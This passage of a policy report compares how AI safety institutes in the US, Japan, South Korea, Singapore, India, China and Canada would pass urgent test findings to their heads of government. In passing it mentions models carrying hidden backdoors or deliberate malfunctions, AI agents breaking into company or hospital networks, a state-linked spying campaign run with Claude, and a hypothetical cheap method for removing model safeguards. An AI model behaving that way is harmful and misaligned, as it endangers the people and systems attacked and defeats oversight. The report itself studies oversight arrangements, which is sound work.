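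The usual argument for keeping a trigger private is that companies and hostile states could exploit it. That argument applies to the threshold but not to the rest of the reporting route. Publishing a requirement that the NSA telephone a particular White House office within six hours of a certain kind of result would tell an attacker almost nothing about the test, but it would let a congressional committee check afterwards whether anyone had made the call.

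*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks before the US finalised its voluntary testing framework. Such incidents begin in a company's own test environment, possibly before anyone has asked the NSA about the model. It is not public whether the framework requires participating companies to report them.

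### How Washington heard about Mythos

The US government formed its response to Mythos before any of these arrangements existed. Anthropic had at first given only a limited group of companies and organisations access to the model, so that they could look for security weaknesses. The government was in a poor position to talk to Anthropic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

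Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and took his concerns to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Wiles did not normally deal with AI day to day, but she was receptive, which helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

A warning about a frontier model thus reached Wiles, the president's closest official, through the Treasury. Axios does not mention a test by the centre as Bessent's source, and bankers or the company itself could equally well have alerted him. The warning got through because the danger concerned his department and Wiles would listen to him. A warning about a model with alarming knowledge of pathogens would have needed a different cabinet secretary, one whose department handled that danger and who also had access to Wiles.

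### Amazon's complaint and the export controls

The same two departments, Treasury and Commerce, were at the centre of the June confrontation with Anthropic. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, raised safety concerns about Anthropic. Bessent was its point of contact, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. On 12 June Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls, and Anthropic took down Mythos and a second model, Fable. The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

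It is not established whether Amazon's complaint led to the letter. Axios reports both in the same article but does not claim that one caused the other, or give the complaint's date or content. Some circumstantial evidence supports a link. The dispute deepened a quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and the complaint is one obvious way that could have happened.

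However, Lutnick signed the letter, not Bessent. The administration had also been wary of Mythos for months, and the centre had apparently just tested it. Any of these could have been enough, so although the complaint plausibly contributed, the evidence does not show that it was the cause.

The centre's role is just as uncertain. After the letter went out, Chris Fall, then the centre's director, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit. No public account traces the decision to a finding by the centre, and officials have not credited testers with supplying the evidence.

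| Stage | What public sources establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Amazon took safety concerns to Bessent | When, what the concerns were, and whether Bessent passed them to Lutnick or Trump |
| Testing | The centre's staff seem to have tested the model days before the takedown | Who read the result, and when |
| Decision | Lutnick signed the export-control letter on 12 June | Who proposed it and on what evidence |
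| Aftermath | Fall held technical meetings; the models returned on 1 July | Whether a new test led to their return |

The news reached the president quickly. Within about a week of the letter, both secretaries appeared with Trump at a G7 press conference. The June case shows that the American system can move quickly from concern to drastic action, at least when a large company and two cabinet secretaries take an interest, but it is not evidence that a tester at the centre could have prompted the same response.

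Amazon went to the treasury secretary, although the centre is industry's official point of contact for testing. One of Axios's sources said that companies and infrastructure operators trust Bessent as a "sober actor". This route depends on who holds the office, because companies might not contact a successor they trusted less.

The case also predates the August framework, so it shows what officials did without written rules. It does not prove that the new rules would fail, but it does raise a doubt about them. Trump's order of 2 June disclaimed compulsory licensing, and ten days later his commerce secretary used a separate power to force two models off the market. Companies will remember what happened to Anthropic when they decide whether to show the government an alarming result under the voluntary framework.

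### Who has the president's ear

Trump's AI advisers changed several times during 2026. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures, had designed much of his AI policy. Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, and Krishnan planned to leave at the end of June. Axios reported that influence was passing to Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on Sacks and Krishnan's work inside the White House. Cairncross was losing his head of policy, Thomas Lind, and with him some of the little technical expertise the administration had.

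In the autumn Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, which news reports usually call the AI task force. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the period began with the charter, it ends in mid-February 2027.

The Force asked the science council for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control and accountability of models. This list restores biology, which the June order left out, and adds the risk of people losing control of a model. But the report will take months and is meant to advise on a policy decision. Nothing published so far makes the Force responsible for receiving urgent test results.

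No published account appears to list the centre as a member of the Force. The most likely link is through some of the centre's officials, who are reportedly moving to the White House. If they do move, they may be able to brief the Force without belonging to it.

The administration's public statements about the Force also leave out CISA. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), published when the plans first emerged, found no role for the agency. Four weeks later, experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. The agency's absence matters more after a warning than before it. If testers discover that a model can shut down water plants, the president can be told quickly, but somebody then has to reach the thousands of utilities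 that run the plants, which is normally CISA's job.

The June order gives CISA a leading role, so on paper it helps set the tests and advises the NSA director on which models are covered. The two arrangements are poorly coordinated, so an agency that knows about a dangerous model through one of them may have no say in the body that advises the president on what to do.

### The security channel under the five-part test

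| Part | Biden's memorandum, until 5 June 2026 | Trump's order, public text | What secrecy leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None for an urgent report | A cyber threshold that makes a model "covered" | The threshold, and whether crossing it requires an alert |
| Sender | The institute | The director of the NSA, who makes the decision | Who stands in for the director, and who reports other dangers |
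| Recipient | The president, through the national security adviser | The National Cyber Director and the science adviser, among others consulted | Whether anyone must then brief the president |
| Deadline | 270 days for the first report, then yearly | None for passing on a result | Whether the framework or the classified annex sets one |
| Fallback | None | None | Whether an official may go round an absent or unwilling superior |

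Biden's memorandum specified who would report to the president, but required the report only once a year. Trump's order is triggered when a model crosses the NSA's threshold, a yes-or-no test that officials could apply consistently. The model is then designated, which opens the way to early access and a choice of trusted partners. Designation also brings an obligation to consult White House officials, who decide whether to inform Trump.

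Secrecy matters more here than in Britain or the Commerce Department. Outsiders cannot read at least two relevant documents, the framework and the annex to the June memorandum, and intelligence agencies have long had their own ways to alert a president at any hour. The NSA probably has an internal procedure for a model that could disable the power grid. The centre may have less guidance, because it leads unclassified evaluations, and a tester without the right clearance could not check a result against the secret threshold or learn from the annex whom to call.

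As of early December 2026, the security channel has a partial published route, for cyber findings only. It names a sender and officials close to the president, but its trigger is not public. It has no deadline, fallback or duty to brief the president. Biological, chemical and loss-of-control findings have no published route, though an internal or classified one may exist.

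## To whom the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and China answer

Japan's institute is part of a public agency for information technology, South Korea's is part of a research laboratory, and Singapore's is part of a university. India and China each have a network of institutions instead of a single laboratory. A finding in any of these countries therefore has further to go to reach the head of government than one from AISI in Britain. Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have AI councils chaired by the head of government, which look like a more direct route on an organisation chart.

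| Country | Host body | Parent department | Legal basis | Council above | Link to cyber or security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Economy ministry and Digital Agency | Government decision of 2024 | AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister | Security bodies sit on the institute's own council |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Ministry of Science and ICT | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Presidential Council on National AI Strategy | No published agreement found |
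| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Digital ministry, through its media and technology authority | Designation in May 2024 | National AI Council, chaired by the prime minister | No published agreement found |
| India | Partner institutions of the IndiaAI Mission | Electronics ministry | Ministerial decision | AI Governance Group, proposed in 2025 | Shares a ministry with the national cyber response team |
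| China | An association of universities, laboratories and state institutes | None named publicly | None found | None named publicly | Only through individual members |

### Who supervises Japan's institute

The Japanese government founded its institute in February 2024, two months after Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, asked for one. Its secretariat is inside IPA, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency supervise. According to J-AISI (2026), the institute's July presentation, twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organisations take part in its work. The presentation gives IPA two English names, "Innovation Platform Agency" and "IT Promotion Agency".

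Two bodies steer the institute. A council led by Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, deals with government policy on AI safety. A steering committee under the institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, assesses its projects. The council includes the National Security Secretariat, which serves Japan's National Security Council, as well as the National Cybersecurity Office, the National Police Agency and the defence ministry. The institute reports its plans and results to the council, so there is a public record of Japan's security bodies receiving information from it. Public documents don't show the same for AISI. The wording suggests periodic reports on a work programme, though, and the presentation doesn't mention alerts.

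Tasking for Japan's institute starts with the prime minister. On 19 December 2025 Sanae Takaichi told the AI strategy minister, Kimi Onoda, and the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to aim for an institute of 200 people, like Britain's. It then had 31, some of them on loan from other jobs. A Cabinet Office paper from the following month, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, records both the instruction and the funding. The government had put 8.8 billion yen into strengthening the institute, against 380 million yen in the previous year's supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office would transfer the funds to METI on 30 January, and METI would then pass them to IPA.

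The Cabinet Office, which makes AI policy, finances the institute but does not formally supervise it. The governing party wanted it to become a joint supervisor, which would require changing the law. In July the institute's presentation still listed only METI and the Digital Agency as supervisors.

The minister in charge has since changed. By November, Shunji Furukawa was both digital minister and minister for AI strategy, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report on the government's review of its AI law. Furukawa is therefore responsible for both the policy and one of the host body's two supervisors, which makes the digital minister a sensible first contact. But METI's minister could claim the same role, and no published rule sets the order between them.

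Another difficulty is that Murakami, the most obvious person to send the institute's reports, has a second demanding job as group chief data officer at the insurance company Sompo. Three deputies, one of them the secretary general, could stand in.

### What Japan's institute could report

In its April 2026 draft plan, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, the Cabinet Office acknowledged that the institute, unlike its counterparts abroad, had been unable to build evaluation tools or test models by itself. The institute had not checked models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions, and because it lacked staff and money, it had produced only guides for companies. By November, a government working group was describing it as carrying out safety evaluations of AI models, so either its abilities had grown over the summer or the group was using "safety evaluations" loosely.

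For now, Japan's reporting route matters mostly for news from abroad. Under the April plan, the institute would collect and assess information on AI incidents and share it with the cyber office, the security secretariat, the defence ministry and METI. The plan specifically mentions incidents abroad and information not covered by existing reporting lines. This implies that officials expect some warnings to have no route at present, and it is the closest thing to an acknowledgement of a gap in any Japanese document.

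But the plan only proposes to study such an arrangement. Its timetable sets aside fiscal year 2026, which ends in March 2027, for working out how to share security information. It schedules the collecting, sharing and responding for the period to fiscal year 2028. Ministries were to second thirteen people to the institute, three of them for security work. The government also intends to use its security clearance system, which would let staff handle classified warnings, including those that allied governments may not be willing to send to people without clearance.

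Murakami (2026) said in *JAI-Trust*, a May presentation on a Japanese testing project, that one of the institute's purposes is to deter events that threaten national security by collecting, analysing and sharing information early. This purpose does not settle how quickly an official should report, since it would equally support ringing the security secretariat at midnight or putting the item on the agenda for the next meeting.

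### The law that Japan is drafting

Japan's AI Act, in full force since September 2025, gives the state few ways to find out what companies know. Article 16 lets the government gather information, analyse cases where people's rights have been harmed, and offer guidance and advice, but it carries no penalties. Some companies have refused to cooperate with inquiries under this article, according to the working group's outline of 18 November 2026, as described in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

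The outline would require providers of the most capable models to take safety measures and report serious harm to the state. It covers models that people could misuse for cyber-attacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and models that behave in unexpected ways. The law would apply to foreign companies if enough people in Japan used their services. The state could recommend measures and issue orders, but it would punish a company only for ignoring a demand or an order.

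Urgent findings would be handled differently depending on whether serious harm has happened or is only possible. The proposed duty on companies to report begins when serious harm occurs, which is a fairly usable trigger but a late one. The outline also says that the government must be able to collect information quickly when serious harm is possible. In that case the government has to request the information, which it can do only if somebody has alerted it.

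The outline also proposes a larger but unspecified role for the institute. The institute would become part of a legal reporting line if it received the companies' reports. If another office received them, the institute might see a report only when that office wanted technical advice. The working group has published neither the capability threshold nor a date for the bill. At its first meeting, in October, members also raised the possibility of emergency orders in cases that affect public safety, which would allow a fast warning to lead to an order.

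Japan has published no trigger, sender, deadline or fallback for its institute's urgent findings under the five-part test. It comes closest to meeting the test on the recipient. The April plan lists four bodies that should receive incident information, but the prime minister is not among them, and the arrangement was still a proposal. As of early December 2026, no published route had been found, though an internal or classified one may exist.

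### South Korea's institute has a law of its own

The South Korean government decided in October 2024 to set up its institute inside ETRI, a large state-funded laboratory, as Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported. The institute opened the next month, before the National Assembly had passed the AI Basic Act. The Act then gave the science minister the power to establish, designate or operate such a body, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

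Of the five countries, only South Korea has an Act with an article devoted to its institute. In the version promulgated in January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists the institute under Article 12 and the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy under Article 7. A minister would need the Assembly's approval to abolish the institute's legal basis, while a British minister could reorganise AISI by ministerial decision.

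A legal basis does not by itself create a duty to report. The OECD summarises the South Korean institute's purpose as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. If testers there found that a model could disable a hospital, the finding would clearly fall within that purpose, but the purpose doesn't specify whom they should inform or by when.

The institute's powers may also be narrower than its purpose. ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that the Assembly should amend Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate systems already in use. ITIF wants the institute to test models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. If ITIF reads the law correctly, the institute lacks a clear mandate to look for dangers in products on the market, where an urgent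 finding is most likely to require same-day action.

In South Korea, the chain from the safety institute to the president is fairly long. The institute's head works within ETRI, which answers to the science ministry through a council that oversees state research laboratories. The science minister has ranked as a deputy prime minister since October 2025, so news that reaches the minister should get to the president quickly. Developers of the largest models must send the results of their own safety work to the same minister, who may learn of a danger from a company before the institute knows about it.

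The institute could work with two security agencies. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, which is a science ministry agency, handles cyber incidents in the private sector. The National Intelligence Service protects government networks and answers directly to the president. An agreement with the intelligence service would probably give the institute its fastest route to the president, but none has been made public. As of early December 2026, South Korea has also not published a route for urgent findings to pass from the institute to the council, though an internal or classified one may exist.

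### Why a council chaired by the head of government is not a route for alerts

Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters consists of the prime minister and every other minister. South Korea's president chairs a council in which people from outside government form the majority, according to a summary of the Act by the law firm Shin & Kim. Raising an alarm with either body is not the same as raising it with the leader, because whether the leader hears it depends on when the body meets, what is on the agenda and who is invited.

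Japan's headquarters was set up in September 2025 and had met five times by 10 July 2026, according to the prime minister's office in *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). That is roughly one meeting every two months, so a tester who discovered something the day after a meeting would have to wait weeks to raise it, unless somebody used a different channel or called a special session. In July the ministers discussed a new basic plan for AI and strategies for particular industries. Officials had spent months preparing both, and such a council exists to handle this kind of business.

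Ministries set the agenda. In Japan, the AI strategy minister chairs a promotion council of senior officials below the headquarters. The council's working-level committee discussed the future of the institute in April 2026 on the basis of a Cabinet Office paper. In South Korea, the science ministry reported the draft of the AI Basic Act's detailed rules to the presidential council in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. An institute with alarming news would therefore need a ministry to put it on the agenda, and the ministry could ask for another round of checks first.

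Japan's institute has no seat on the headquarters, whose members are all ministers, but it may attend the lower-level promotion council when invited. The headquarters' decision of September 2025, *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025), puts members from the security secretariat, the cyber office and the police on the promotion council, and lets its chair add members or ask other people to attend. In South Korea, no published document found so far gives the institute a seat on the presidential council or a right to submit a paper to it.

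Murakami has one regular point of contact with a minister, the government's expert panel on AI strategy. The director attended its April meeting as a member, with Onoda present, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回） 議事概要* (2026). The sixth meeting was in late June. Its minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (2026), list an official of the cyber office as an observer but do not list Murakami among the members present. Murakami may have been busy, but a warning system that depended on the panel would have failed that day.

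A prime minister who chairs a council on AI is probably interested enough in the subject to take an urgent call about it. That is the real benefit of these councils, because ministers who have attended several meetings on AI will need less explanation in an emergency and will know which colleague is responsible. But the call has to happen outside the council, and whether anyone must make it depends on rules that neither country has published. A council could adopt such a rule in a single meeting by instructing a named official to inform the prime minister's office within a set number of hours of a certain test result.

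### Singapore's institute in a university

Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state body that promotes and regulates the digital industry, gave the existing centre this additional role. NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the designation to 22 May 2024. The designation is the institute's legal basis, and Singapore has not passed a law on the institute.

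The institute's funders are likely to have influence over it. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*, IMDA and the National Research Foundation have funded the centre with a $50 million grant since October 2022, well before it became the institute. The foundation is a department of the Prime Minister's Office, so that office helps to pay for the testers, though a research grant is a poor guide to who reads the results.

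IMDA matters more from day to day. The Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes the centre and IMDA as partners in driving the country's work on AI safety. IMDA belongs to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, whose minister in 2025 was Josephine Teo, according to TechNode Global. Bad news would therefore probably pass from a university laboratory to IMDA, then to the minister and finally to the prime minister.

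Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is formally part of the Prime Minister's Office, but the digital ministry manages it. This is helpful because the same ministry oversees both the authority behind the institute and the agency that would have to warn hospitals and power companies. Britain divided comparable responsibilities between departments in July 2026. In a government as small as Singapore's, where officials know one another, an informal call could well reach the prime minister the same evening.

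The centre's published tasks are those of a research body, including testing, safer model design and ways to tell whether content is genuine. It also offers "science-based input" to Singapore's AI governance, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About us*. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists joint research, shared practices and the training of experts as what Singapore wants from its foreign counterparts, but does not mention an exchange of warnings.

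University staff normally publish their results and discuss them with colleagues, so when a laboratory makes a dangerous finding, somebody has to decide quickly to suspend the usual rules. AISI does not have this problem because its staff are not university employees. The agreement between IMDA and the university may cover such cases, but neither has published a procedure.

In February 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council that he would chair. Its job is to drive the use of AI in important industries, so as a channel for alerts it has the same limits as the councils in Tokyo and Seoul. As of early December 2026, no published route for urgent findings had been found for Singapore. An internal route may exist, and it could be quite short because the government is so compact.

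### India's network and its governance bodies

India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and chose a hub-and-spoke design for it. Universities, laboratories and companies carry out projects as the spokes. The hub is in the IndiaAI Mission, a large public programme that also pays for computing power and training. A division of the Digital India Corporation, a government-owned company, runs the mission for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

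The design suits a big country with strong universities and few specialists in testing frontier models, but it makes it hard to tell who would send an urgent finding. A professor in Chennai who discovers something alarming during a funded project works for a university. The project's contract is with the mission, whose staff may treat a message from the professor as a progress report. Unless the contract says otherwise, the professor might reasonably phone the model's developer, write to the ministry or start drafting a paper.

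In November 2025 the ministry published AI governance guidelines that described a fuller structure. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy among ministries and regulators, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The safety institute would supply research, testing and advice on standards. The guidelines are voluntary and create no new legal duties. They also recommended a national database of AI incidents, which would help officials notice patterns, though incidents would normally be recorded only after something had gone wrong.

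The Governance Group differs from the Japanese and South Korean councils in that the guidelines did not propose the prime minister as its chair. Its range of members would be useful in an alert, since a dangerous finding about banks or telephone networks would concern several regulators at once. But it would still be a committee with scheduled meetings, so an alert might have to wait for the next one.

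Since 2022, India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, has required companies and public bodies to report many listed kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. CERT-In belongs to the same ministry as the IndiaAI Mission. The rule would apply if a model broke into somebody's network, but it probably wouldn't cover a test showing that a model could do so, because no attack would have taken place.

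A serious case could move from CERT-In to the National Security Council Secretariat, which coordinates cyber security across the government and serves the national security adviser, one of the officials closest to the prime minister. However, a search found no published route in India for urgent findings, including any link that would bring a test result to CERT-In or the Secretariat. This conclusion rests largely on documents from 2022 to 2025, and a later order could have changed the position.

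### China's association and the state bodies behind it

The China AI Safety and Development Association introduced itself abroad in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It includes well-known universities, laboratories and state research institutes, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, and its most visible work has been representing Chinese experts at international meetings.

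The association's resemblance to AISI is therefore limited. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but no public document assigns it to test models for the government or to report to a minister. Some of its members test models and advise ministries themselves. If one of them made a serious finding, it would presumably reach the government through that member's existing contacts, and the association might learn of it later or not at all.

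Beijing is doing more to represent itself abroad on AI. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation based in Shanghai, as the Japanese Cabinet Office noted in its April plan. A foreign official with an urgent warning for China might contact the association, because it is the body with a public presence in English. It is unclear whether anyone there would have the authority to act on the warning or a duty to pass it on.

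The state bodies that would handle an AI emergency are much more powerful. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services, including public AI services, and also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms networks and much of the technology industry. The national emergency plan, which the leadership revised in early 2025, mentions AI security among the risks to watch. That April, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, that China needed early warning and emergency response for AI.

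China's rules for reporting cyber incidents are unusually precise. Under measures in force since November 2025, an operator of critical infrastructure must report a significant incident within an hour to the authority that supervises its sector and to the police. If the incident is grave enough, the supervising authority must inform the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security within half an hour. An annex grades the severity of incidents by their effects.

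These measures meet almost every requirement of the five-part test for reporting up to an office that serves a commission under the country's leader. But like India's six-hour rule, they apply only to incidents. They would not cover a laboratory in Shanghai that saw an unreleased model take over a simulated power grid, because the laboratory would not be an infrastructure operator and nobody would yet have suffered an attack. The public rules also cover reporting only as far as the CAC and the ministry, and it is not public how quickly either must tell Xi.

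China thus has a partial published route for reporting cyber incidents, but no route for reporting test results has come to light. The party's internal reporting system is secret and reputedly demanding, so the lack of a public document is particularly weak evidence that no such route exists. The only firm conclusion is that the association is the wrong place to look for one.

### Alerts to ministers in 2025 and 2026

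There is no public case from 2025 or 2026 of an institute in these five countries alerting a minister to an urgent finding. Three episodes in Japan, which has the fullest record, come close, but in each the news seems to have come from a source other than the institute.

Murakami attended a meeting between Takaichi and the head of Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the institute and the company signed a memorandum on evaluating AI. The director has therefore been present when the prime minister discussed AI safety, but the meeting was a courtesy call by the company, and the published account covers cooperation and investment.

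A few weeks later Anthropic revealed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude for a largely automated spying campaign. The Cabinet Office summarized the episode in its January 2026 paper and credited the company. Japanese officials were evidently following the threat, but they took the facts from a developer's public report.

Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in London and Washington in the spring, also changed Japanese policy. In June, about six months after adopting its first basic plan for AI, the government issued a draft revision. The draft pointed to the growing risk of cyber-attacks using advanced models, and officials had models such as Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. It called for closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers. The article does not suggest that the institute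 had tested Mythos or warned about it.

Japan's institute may be silent because it could not test models by itself, at least until April, which is a simpler explanation than secrecy. The silence from South Korea and Singapore is harder to interpret because they have published less about what their testers can do.

Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to a ten-member international network that Britain coordinates and that includes the United States. India and China are not members. J-AISI describes the network's activities as technical workshops, bilateral meetings and gatherings of directors, and Japan says in its April plan that it hopes to use the network to share information about incidents. If AISI found a threat to power stations across Asia, its staff could call colleagues in Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore whom they had met at workshops, but they would probably have to reach Delhi and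 Beijing through diplomats or the national cyber agencies.

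## To whom Canada's institute answers, with Australia and France for comparison

Canada's AI Safety Institute is part of a government department, which should put it closer to a minister than an institute in a laboratory or university would be. But other organisations do much of its research, so a finding could originate far from the minister responsible for the institute. Australia also placed its institute in its industry department. France divided control of its institute between an economic directorate and the secretariat that handles defence and security for the prime minister.

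### One department and two research streams

The Canadian government launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, leads it, as Brooks (2024) reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. Its abbreviation is CAISI, which the American centre also used until autumn 2026, so a headline about "CAISI" could refer to either.

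The fullest account of the Canadian institute's structure is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in the House of Commons. A dedicated office in the department coordinates policy and deals with foreign partners. Two other organisations manage most of the research.

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a research organisation outside government. It runs a grant programme under a contribution agreement, a contract in which the department pays for work on agreed conditions. Academics propose the research questions. CIFAR announced ten projects in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation and models that follow human values, and two larger ones that November. The department was already using contribution agreements with CIFAR before the safety institute existed, according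 to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0*.

The National Research Council (NRC), the government's research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses, under a memorandum of understanding with the department. According to the briefing, there are 13 projects, including work on deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous AI agents and new ways to evaluate models. The launch text quoted in Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* also mentions cybersecurity as a possible subject.

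Ministers and officials can therefore tell the NRC to test a particular danger, but under the CIFAR programme they mostly choose among ideas that researchers propose.

### The minister and the money

François-Philippe Champagne launched Canada's institute when he was innovation minister. Since May 2025 it has answered to Evan Solomon, the country's first minister for AI. He still held the post on 3 December 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026). Solomon is also responsible for the economic development agency for southern Ontario.

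The institute began with C$50 million over five years. The national AI strategy of June 2026 promised another C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of models (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). The strategy gives no time period for this spending. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) repeated the promise of evaluations when Mark Carney launched the strategy.

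Solomon's strategy also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. Like Britain's AI minister, he therefore has to both promote AI and hear about its risks.

No Act of Parliament establishes the institute. An earlier AI bill would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, but it lapsed in January 2025. Without that power, Solomon might have to ask the company for help, even if a warning reached him within the hour.

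It is also uncertain how often the institute will have such a warning to give. A senior official told The Logic that, at the launch, the government had not decided which risks to test for or whether to examine models before release. Much of the testing described since then has been modest. In joint exercises led by Singapore and Britain, the institute helped evaluate models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. It has also agreed to collaborate with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, on safety research and testing. The NRC's work on autonomous agents seems more likely to produce an urgent finding than most of the other projects.

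### Published too soon, or seen by too few

The split between CIFAR and the NRC creates opposite risks. Suppose a doctoral student in Toronto, funded by a CIFAR grant, finds a cheap way to remove the safeguards from several commercial models. The student tells a supervisor, who alerts the companies, as security researchers usually do, and then submits a paper. CIFAR may hear of the finding in the next progress report, and the department some weeks after that. If the paper appears online first, Solomon could learn of it from a journalist.

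Publishing is part of the job for researchers in the CIFAR programme, as it is at Singapore's university institute. CIFAR's president, Stephen Toope, said at the launch that the programme would advance AI safety research "for the benefit of all" (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). A government that wanted to read every result before publication would lose some of the best researchers. Most of the CIFAR projects announced so far also concern slower-moving problems. One of the two larger projects deals with fake evidence in the courts, and the other with AI models that handle dialects unfairly.

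An NRC project is more likely to have the opposite problem. If its team found that an AI agent could break into a hospital network unaided, the result would go to the institute's office in ISED, where officials could keep it confidential while they checked it. The Cyber Centre, which would have to warn hospitals, might not hear of it until someone at ISED decided to tell it.

The government's descriptions of the two arrangements include no duty to pass on an alarming result, though the agreements themselves may contain one. For example, the department's contract with CIFAR could require grant holders to telephone a named official before publishing a dangerous method.

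In July 2026 the institute published advice on what evaluators should share publicly so that people understand their results and use them responsibly, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. But the promise of "transparent evaluations" does not settle how long officials should withhold a finding that could help an attacker.

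### Across to the cyber agency

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, runs the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), which helps protect government networks and warns companies about attacks. CSE answers to the defence minister, David McGuinty. The institute is in another minister's department, so its findings have to go from that department to an agency under a different minister.

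The national AI strategy does not make the institute responsible for telling the Communications Security Establishment about a dangerous model. It comes close when it promises to work with security and intelligence agencies on research, testing and the use of Canadian technologies for cyber defence and threat detection, and with frontier AI companies and foreign partners to protect critical systems from advanced AI. However, the promise about security agencies is mainly about using Canadian technology.

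In *AI for All, Security for Whom?*, Eom (2026) finds the same weakness in the strategy as a whole. The strategy scatters security work across its chapters and names no single function to coordinate it. It includes many preventive measures, such as evaluations and watermarks, but no framework for a major incident involving AI. Eom allows that Canada may keep its military AI planning in classified channels, and the same could be true of alerts.

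Warnings from abroad may get through more easily. On 13 October 2026, Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security and agreed to share more information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of Canada, Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and CSE is one of its Canadian members.

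A sensitive warning from Britain's AISI could therefore reach CSE before it reached Canada's institute. CSE already knows how to brief senior officials on secret reports from allies. A Canadian test result would have to start in the industry department, so a British finding might well reach Carney sooner than a Canadian one.

### The last step to the prime minister

The Privy Council Office (PCO) is the prime minister's department. A finding could reach it from CSE or directly from ISED, and would naturally go to the national security and intelligence adviser. According to the PCO's *National Security and Intelligence*, the adviser's duties include giving the prime minister intelligence briefings and advice, including during a crisis. The adviser is also secretary to the National Security Council, a committee of ministers.

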